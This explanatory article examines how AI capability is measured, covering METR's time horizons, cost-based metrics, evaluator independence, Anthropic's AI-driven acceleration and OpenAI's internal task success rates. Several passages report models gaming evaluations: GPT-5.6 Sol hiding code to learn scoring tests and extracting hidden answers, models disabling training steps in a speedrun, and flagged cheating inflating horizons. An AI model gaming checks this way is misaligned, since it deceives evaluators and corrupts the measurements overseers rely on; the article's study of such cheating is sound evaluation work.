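Individual benchmarks varied even more. Among the 16 that gave a usable horizon, estimates ranged from 15 seconds for a type of arithmetic puzzle to 2.6 hours for judging from an agent's actions whether it was sabotaging its task. An average over such different skills depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the collection happens to include.

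METR estimated Astra's time horizon on TH2 at about a work week, roughly 60 to 160 times as long as the estimate without written reasoning. Written reasoning may not account for the whole difference, because on TH2 Astra also had tools and worked on entirely different tasks.

### Which tasks can go into a suite

Practical constraints determine much of what a suite contains. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and it has to pay people to do them. A year-long project with a dozen colleagues and an undecided client would meet none of these criteria and would be too expensive.

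Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work as a result. Automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended solutions and value judgements. None of the original tasks involved working with or competing against others, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. In the original paper, agents did worse on the messier tasks, which suggests that a suite with more of them would have given shorter horizons.

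Other benchmarks face the same constraints, even those designed to be realistic. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, because live sites change and block automated visitors. If a job had too many acceptable outcomes to score reliably, the team tightened the instructions or dropped the job. Mertens and colleagues could not include work that required opening files or going back and forth with other people. Each step makes the results more reliable but the tasks less like ordinary work.

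These constraints also favour the kind of work that developers train models to do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores, so the method works best where a program can do the scoring. Newsroom America notes that the method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Tasks that are easy to score in a benchmark are usually easy to score in training too. For this reason, METR expects nearly all benchmarks to be easier for models than real tasks in the same field, even when no benchmark task has leaked into the training data.

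The effect on the trend is less certain. A constant gap between benchmarks and real tasks would leave the doubling time unchanged. But if training mostly improves what is easy to score, the gap widens over time and the benchmark trend is faster than the trend on real tasks. The 2025 computer-use results fit a constant gap, since horizons were much shorter than in other fields but grew at a similar rate. However, computer use was the only field in METR's comparison with very short horizons, and it is also work that a program can score. METR said it did not know whether the gap for real work was constant or widening. TH2, the November 2026 suite from Kinniment and colleagues, includes more open-ended tasks, which provides some evidence on the question but also changes the mix of tasks again.

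## Experiments with longer, costlier and harder-to-check tasks

By the spring of 2026, METR's task suite had too few hard tasks to bound the best models' horizons, and it contained only work that a program could score. METR has since tried to overcome both limits. In its update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that public models' abilities in AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

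### Longer tasks

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week on TH2 is more than twice the 16 hours beyond which TH1.1 was unreliable.

Timing people on tasks of this length is expensive. METR paid its original baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, and only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. At that success rate, getting three successful completions of a 40-hour task would take about six attempts. If the failed attempts lasted as long as the successful ones, the six would cost $12,000 to $24,000 before bonuses. The roughly $150,000 that METR spent timing people on the whole original suite would cover between six and twelve such tasks. Each baseliner would also have to be free for a week.

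A horizon of a work week therefore depends heavily on how well METR estimates the length of long projects. If its estimates are generally too high or too low, the horizon shifts, and a doubling time measured over a period as short as a year could change considerably. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours 13 months later. That is 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimates, Astra's horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time is 5.2 months. If they take twice as long, the doubling time is 2.9 months. This calculation is rough because the two horizons come from different suites.

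Automatic scoring also becomes harder to trust when models look for ways around it. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions for one task to reveal information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR believes that how often a model cheats can also depend partly on how the prompts are worded. Because models may cheat, someone has to check the passing solutions, which takes more work for a week-long task than for a short one.

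### The cost of an improvement

A time horizon records whether an agent finished a task but not what the attempt cost. In the summer of 2026, METR proposed a measure that includes cost, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. In earlier tests, METR had noticed that agents often beat people on cheap, simple tasks but fell behind as budgets grew and the work got harder.

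The measure needs a task with a continuous score, to show how much the score improves with each extra dollar spent. It also converts human labour, computing for experiments and the cost of running the model into dollars.

METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and the time of METR's study, the volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. To find out what this work would have cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

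METR then gave each model up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. The models started from the March 2026 record, which people had already optimised heavily. The last column below multiplies each verified speedup by $2,500.

| Model | Verified speedup | What people would charge for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | about $2,500 |
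| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | about $3,750 |

METR's checks showed that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. METR's estimates of the expenditure horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300. They could hardly have been much higher, because people can achieve a 1.5% speedup for $3,750, so any larger budget favours people over a model that never gets beyond that speedup. With the full $10,000, people would have achieved a speedup of about 4%.

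The human cost is the least reliable number in this calculation, and METR stresses its uncertainty. The two methods agree, but one relies on two people's memories and the other on a model's rough estimate. The horizon also depends directly on the assumed wage. If a model makes all its gains early, doubling the wage to $300 an hour roughly doubles its horizon.

The Decoder calls the results underwhelming, and METR considers them tiny compared with the estimated $250,000 of human effort that has gone into the contest. But at $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of work, which is similar to the longest time horizons METR had measured on TH1.1 (about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview). The two measures are defined differently, and one contest is weak evidence. However, a model that can do a day or two of useful work and then stops making progress would have an impressively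 long time horizon but contribute little to a project that took people well over a thousand hours.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the models' ideas and estimated that about 70% could in principle go into the project. They admired one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 but considered most of the other ideas to be changes to settings. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

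METR tested no model newer than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and only tested models working alone. Researchers normally use AI as a tool, and a person who knows when to hand over work might do better than either alone. METR does not assume this, because in some of its earlier work people did worse with AI than without it. Settling the question would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers worked with and without AI. METR has since used a constrained version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, as one of five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

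### Tasks that need judgement

A program can time a speedrun, but it can't score much of the work in research, such as choosing a question or designing a good experiment. METR's November update includes two experiments on this kind of work, which Newsroom America describes in a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers, who do this work themselves, scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had used a similar test in September, when it gave Opus 5.5 a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

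The first experiment also shows improvement. METR rates the best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Yet none of the designs was useful. The most likely explanation is that the bar marks competent work, and METR's researchers want more than competence before they spend weeks building an evaluation.

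These results support only weak conclusions. If one in five of a model's designs were useful, a batch of ten would still contain no useful design 11% of the time, or more often if designs by the same model share the same faults. The scores also come from the staff of one organisation, who may have particular tastes and could have been influenced if they knew which designs came from a model.

The two ratings also can't show a trend. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are positions on a scale without units, so no one can calculate a doubling time from them. METR could calculate a horizon for judgement only if it had many such tasks of different lengths and people to score every attempt. Scoring takes time that evaluators often lack. For the September evaluation, METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-check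 tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been cautious about claims of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks researchers need to do much more work to understand why.

### When people do the scoring

METR reports that agents score substantially lower on ordinary programming tasks when human reviewers assess their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Automated tests check whether the code gives the right outputs in the cases they cover, but reviewers also consider whether the code is fit to use.

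A horizon can shorten a great deal if reviewers reject a modest share of the work that passes the tests. In the earlier example, the system has a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7. If reviewers accepted the same share of its test-passing work at every task length, it would have to pass the tests more than half the time to have half of all its attempts accepted. It passes that often only on tasks shorter than 4 hours.

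| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 2 h 54 min |
| 70% | 1 h 5 min |
| 60% | 24 minutes |
| 50% | none |

In this example, when reviewers reject 30% of an agent's passing work, its horizon falls by nearly three-quarters, not by 30%. If they rejected 50%, the agent would have to pass every test on every task to succeed half the time, and the curve never reaches a 100% pass rate.

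If the slope stays the same, the doubling time changes only if reviewers accept a different share of passing work from newer models than from older ones. A single comparison of the two kinds of scoring therefore cannot show whether progress on usable work is as fast as the progress on the chart. The comparison would have to be repeated on successive models.

### Are the tasks too unrealistic to matter?

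Much of Witkin's evidence that the tasks are contrived comes from METR itself. METR's original paper notes that its tasks lack colleagues, scarce resources and mistakes with serious consequences, and that their environments mostly don't change unless the agent changes them. In real work, a customer might change the order or a colleague might edit the same file partway through a task.

METR turned these differences into 16 "messiness factors" and used them to score every task longer than a minute. On the messier half of the tasks, no model from early 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result, since the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

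That goes too far, because a success rate over a group of tasks depends on their length as well as their messiness, so the 30% cannot simply replace a horizon. The 30% figure also describes models that are now well over a year and a half old. But Witkin is right that most people who shared the chart never saw this result, and it would have given them a more sober idea of what the models could do.

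Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection (64 of them) have public solutions. Of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite, Witkin could match 35 to METR's own ratings of contamination risk. Eleven of these had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions, so 60% of the 35 carried some risk. This shows that models had an opportunity to memorise answers, but not that they did. METR's later checks on Opus 4.6 found no sign of memorisation, but they covered only one model, and keeping tasks private is a better safeguard than any check.

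METR never claimed that a horizon measures usefulness at work. In March 2025, it wrote that models at the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how its results related to real-world impact. It now expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If so, a single horizon could not describe knowledge work, even if every task in the suite were realistic.

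More realistic tasks will not remove the difficulty entirely. Lee points out that in many workplaces it is unclear what needs doing, goals change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. A benchmark can hardly include that kind of disagreement, because its tasks have to be scored.

The 2026 results support Witkin's view of the models' level of ability. Models that could finish programming tasks many hours long did not design any evaluation that METR wanted to use, and they barely improved a training method that volunteers had already refined. Both tasks are closer to real research than most tasks in TH1.1.

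The same results count against Witkin on the direction of progress. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, achieved nothing in the speedrun, while two models released within the following year made small but real improvements to a project that was not designed as a test for AI. Ratings for evaluation design rose over a similar period. If the chart measured only skill at contrived tasks, we would have no reason to expect either gain. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one contest and one kind of design work, but both results show improvement, as the chart does.

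The pace of progress is the most doubtful part. The research group Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities and found it in three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that developers have targeted these areas and that a program can easily check the answers, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models no access to external tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

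In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues that mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut tasks and that the gap between METR's benchmark and real work is growing. Naam accepts that METR understands the problem and that its charts may be correct about the benchmark. The evidence is data from inside OpenAI and Google, where agents' time horizons on employees' own tasks are far shorter than those METR reports. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, while Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. This could account for a large part of the gap but not all of it, because Naam finds gaps of more than 30 times at the 80% success level.

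## Results from AI developers and from independent evaluators

When a company releases a model, it publishes its own evidence of what the model can do, usually in an announcement and a system card (a document on the model's tests and risks). Readers often compare the figures in these documents with METR's horizons, although the two measure different things.

| Quantity | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
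| Time horizon | Human time | About 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Run duration | Clock time | More than 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Score on a private test | Share of tasks passed or failed | Errors down from 9% to 0% on a customer's code-editing test |
| Capability index | Points on an arbitrary scale | 150 for GPT-5 |

### Run duration and time horizon

Anthropic's September 2025 announcement, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reports that the company had seen the model stay focused for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks. METR put the model's 50% horizon at about two hours; *tdko's Shortform* gives 113 minutes. Both figures can be right, because the 30 hours are how long the model worked, while the two hours are how long the tasks would take a human.

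According to Fortune (2025), the model spent its 30 hours building an entire software application with minimal oversight. Anthropic had credited Claude Opus 4, released four months earlier, with seven hours, so run duration had more than quadrupled. Over the same four months, the time horizon rose about 40%, from 80 to 113 minutes, according to the figures in *tdko's Shortform*. Anyone who measured ability by run duration would have thought progress was much faster than METR did.

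Anthropic's announcement gives no success rate for such runs and no estimate of how long a person would have needed. Even a complete success would be compatible with METR's result. Suppose the model worked three times as fast as a person, so that the application represented 90 hours of human work. With a horizon of 113 minutes and the average slope on METR's original suite, the success curve predicts that the model would complete about 3% of such projects. A company that tried 30 of them could expect one success and describe it truthfully. (The curve is unreliable that far beyond the suite's longest task, but the point doesn't depend on the exact percentage.)

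Run duration can also be much shorter than the horizon. Ftrain quotes an Anthropic study of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in which only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours at the time. Anthropic warned against comparing the two, because in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it, which doesn't happen in METR's tests.

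The customer whose error rate fell to 0% on a private test may have learned something useful about its own product, but outsiders can't see how hard the test was, and a test on which a model makes no errors can't measure further improvement. Scores on public benchmarks are easier to check, but they still depend on how the developer ran the model. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on its own and 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among several subagents. GPT-5.5 had scored 88.0, so switching to that mode raised the score nearly four times as much as switching models did.

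### Why two careful teams get different results

METR's estimates of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, all obtained within two weeks, differed by more than a factor of five depending on METR's own choices. According to its report, counting cheating attempts as passes and leaving out the seven faulty tasks would together have raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours to more than 17 hours. With OpenAI's own scaffold, the estimate was less than an hour.

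A few cases of cheating can change the estimated horizon substantially. In this evaluation, a monitoring model flagged 27 of 385 attempts at the longer tasks, and human reviewers judged that 14 of those involved cheating. Marking these 14 attempts (about 4%) as failures shortened the horizon by more than a quarter. A developer that trusts its scoring program would publish the longer figure without knowing that it counted cheating as success.

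The problem grows with task length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in early 2026 METR reviewed passes on TH1.1 tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even the estimate that counted cheating attempts as failures had an interval from 5 to 40 hours. METR therefore relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

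How a team counts repeated attempts can have as large an effect. GPT-5, for example, always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and sometimes passed another third. METR uses the share of attempts that passed, which was about half. A team that counted a task as solved if any of six attempts passed would get about two-thirds. At GPT-5's slope of roughly 0.8, that higher rate would lengthen its horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about five and a half hours.

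METR has tried a more extreme form of selecting the best results. It constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used this only to find out how long a horizon its task suite could measure, and warned that the result was heavily biased upwards.

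It is hard to give different models equivalent token budgets. Sato said on LessWrong that METR had meant its early limit of two million tokens to be high enough not to hold models back, but conceded that the limit might be out of date. METR later gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million, partly because OpenAI's interface lacked a setting that METR's scaffold relied on, so each action used more tokens. Two models with the same budget may therefore be able to take very different numbers of actions.

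Teams may also test different versions of a model under the same name. METR received one version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the second was final, and a day later that a bug might have affected that version. METR collected new results and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from February or March 2026, while Anthropic based some of its published scores on the version it launched on 7 April. AISI later found a substantial gap between an early and a later version of the model on some of its cybersecurity tests.

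Some of these differences cancel out when one team tests two models in the same way. Leaving out the seven faulty tasks raised the horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%. A ratio of two horizons from one METR report is therefore more reliable than a comparison of METR's figure for one model with a developer's figure for another.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index combines results from many benchmarks, so no single suite determines the result. Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025).

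The index uses item response theory, which METR's success curve resembles. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

σ is again the logistic function. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 73% and one at 170 should score 95%. Unlike METR, Epoch AI infers the difficulties from the scores, together with the abilities.

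The index links benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one. Suppose model A scored 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, and model B was tested only on the hard one and scored 50%. The index can place B above A and estimate B's score on the easy benchmark. This lets it compare models released years apart that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Because it fits all the scores together, new results can shift the scores of old models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index takes each model's best score on each benchmark from any set-up. The index therefore measures models at their best, whereas METR averages several attempts with one scaffold.

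The index depends less on the choice of a few tasks than a time horizon does, but like any collection of benchmarks, it overrates models that developers have trained to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) train for such tests more aggressively.

### Converting index points into horizons

When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that a gain of about five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. People apply this rule to both the 50% and the 80% horizon, which is reasonable because the two have grown at nearly the same rate.

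Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By the rule, that is 2.8 doublings of the time horizon a year, or one every 4.3 months. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, which is also 4.3 months. The match only weakly confirms either trend, because the rule came from comparing the two measures over much of the same period.

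Different measures can give different results for the same model. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a post about Claude Opus 4.5, took the improvement from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 as the normal pace and calculated how far ahead of that pace Opus 4.5 was. It was 4.5 months ahead on METR's 50% horizon, 1.3 months ahead on the ECI and about a month behind on METR's 80% horizon. The 50% horizon was the outlier, perhaps unsurprisingly, since its confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than 20.

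Anthropic has published its own version of Epoch AI's index, the AECI, in system cards since Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, the AECI uses Epoch AI's method with data on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

The set of benchmarks also changes; for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 behind earlier estimates. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (abstatisticalconsulting), a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI read the scores off Anthropic's chart and used them to predict time horizons. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* repeated the analysis with the smaller set.

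| Model | 50% horizon, first prediction | 50% horizon, second prediction | 80% horizon, second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 h | 15.4 h | 2.2 h |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | — | 20.0 h | 2.8 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (launch version) | 40.3 h | 33.8 h | 4.6 h |

Changing the benchmarks shortened the predicted 50% horizons of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview by 16–18%. In the original fit, the index explained more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% horizon. The close fit is not conclusive, because two quantities that both rise steadily from model to model will usually fit each other well.

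All these 50% predictions lie near or beyond 16 hours, the limit up to which TH1.1 was reliable, so they extend a line past the data used to fit it. Small errors in the line grow quickly there. If one model has a 12-hour horizon and another scores ten points higher, the second model's horizon is 48 hours at five points per doubling, 68 hours at four, and 38 hours at six.

The 80% predictions are within the measurable range, but METR's result for Mythos Preview is an imperfect test of them. The first prediction was 5.5 hours, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. The prediction was for the launch version, whereas METR tested an early version, so the discrepancy could come from the difference between versions or from the conversion. TH2 now allows tests at longer horizons, though its different tasks may also change the relationship that the conversion relies on.

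Two conversions that appear separate can also rely on the same source. The writer Todd contrasted a belief that Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's version of the index, on which the model seemed to represent six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader objected that both claims used the same data points from Anthropic.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most important use of the AECI so far is in METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. It saw scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the study at length.

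METR found that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This wider range is the better one to use, because the 95% interval does not account for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

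Part of the increase appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. METR also included an unreleased model from 2022. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included the new models. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

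Leaving out the unreleased models would understate what Anthropic can build. But including them requires care with dates, because a model may exist for weeks before its release. METR allowed 60 days between the two in an earlier forecast for OpenAI. Dating some models by the end of training and others by their release would make a trend look faster or slower than it was.

#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

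METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and stressed that the number was very uncertain. On the simplest reading, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2, so progress was roughly 1.6 times as fast with AI.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. Nobody can rerun Anthropic's year without AI, so the 80% figure is a judgement based on interviews and internal data, and is less certain than the 1.9 figure.

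In informal polls, employees using the best internal model gave much higher figures for themselves, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. If they did, the index should have risen much more steeply.

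METR gave two reasons why its estimate of a 1.9-times acceleration could be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Public data give the second reason some support, as Epoch AI finds that growth of the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. If growth ran at about half the later pace for six months of a two-year baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times relative to the whole baseline would be only about 1.7 times relative to its faster part. As a forecast, METR's estimate could instead be too low if AI takes over more kinds of research work.

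METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months. But it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

#### What Anthropic redacted

METR had written a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on the missing material, which they did.

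Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and that many of them matched his own.

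thezvi praises Anthropic for allowing the study but calls the redactions aggressive, and wants Congress to obtain the full report. METR's own position is close to this criticism. It acknowledged that the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal. Its researchers and Anthropic's were also unsure how to interpret some of the evidence, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

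McCandlish's argument is a good reason to withhold a training method, but it is less convincing for a conclusion that governments may act on. In that case, a confidential review by a second team would help without revealing anything to competitors. The redactions also weaken some findings more than others. Readers can at least examine the index scores behind the 1.9, but they must take the 80% and the absence of bottlenecks largely on trust.

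According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

### How independent the evaluators are

METR depends on developers mainly for access to their models, and it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the company refuses. It accepts free computing credits from developers but no payment. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably pay for much of its own computing.

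METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve its posts. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential details, and it changed no conclusions after their review. But METR said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the work as robust formal oversight.

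An evaluator with access to a model still cannot verify everything. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not suppressed the model's relevant capabilities or directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR stated that it had not verified these assurances independently.

The terms of independent evaluations have varied a good deal. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a joint report. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR as saying that the companies approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

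Two newer arrangements place evaluators inside companies for longer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work on site. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

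| Work | The developer's rights over publication |
|---|---|
| METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol evaluations | OpenAI reviews and approves the post |
| Four-company report, early 2026 | Companies approve the release of non-public evidence |
| Study at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Anthropic may redact any non-public information |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic may require narrow redactions but has no veto |
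| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |

Embedded evaluators can follow internal models as they appear, which isn't possible when testing a finished product. The value of this access depends largely on how strictly Anthropic interprets "narrow". Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may also come to share the staff's assumptions, a familiar concern about bank examiners stationed at the banks they supervise.

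METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May 2026, while it still needed Anthropic's cooperation, METR (2026) published a review which found that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review criticised, among other things, the sample size and framing of a staff survey. Anthropic then gave METR more access rather than ending the relationship, as a company that wanted only praise might have done.

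A less obvious limit is which models get evaluated. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of which came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models. In the summer of 2026, its page still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR has limited capacity, and it publishes a horizon only when the model is public and it is confident in the estimate.

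These gaps matter most when someone uses the chart to date progress. If METR skips the first model to reach a given horizon, the chart shows that horizon months late. The delay is longer if companies' internal models are counted. Metavert reports that METR put the public frontier at about 12 hours in early 2026 and judged that internal models were probably already at 16 hours or more.

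## Success rates on real work inside AI companies

An outside evaluator sees a company's research only while the company allows it, but the company has a continuous record of what its staff ask agents to do. OpenAI published success rates from such records in September and November 2026, and Google DeepMind published a similar chart in October. These tasks come from real work, so they include the vague instructions and faulty tools that benchmark designers try to remove.

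### How OpenAI counted successes

The September data cover coding-agent sessions by members of OpenAI's research organisation from January to July. An "agentic classifier" (an AI agent that labels records) judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

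OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier can't determine the outcome of 40 of 100 tasks, and 28 of the other 60 succeeded. The reported rate is 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. OpenAI also dropped any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. At 50 sessions, sampling error alone is as much as 14 percentage points in either direction.

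A success in the September data could include human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The headline rates in November count only what agents completed on their own. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so a September rate and a November rate are not directly comparable. The November series gives these figures:

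| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If typical tasks in the two rows take 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, METR's formula gives a rough horizon for each column. The 50% horizon is about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, far shorter than on METR's chart. That is one doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's 4.3 months for models since 2023.

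In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes the words "under human direction", which makes the announcement easier to reconcile with a 35% success rate without help on tasks of a day or less. If no more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed help in October, the success rate with help was between 35% and 70%.

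### Differences between kinds of work

Success rates vary widely across research tasks, which an average hides. OpenAI gives three of the rates below, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds the rates for technical questions and for building environments.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
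| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

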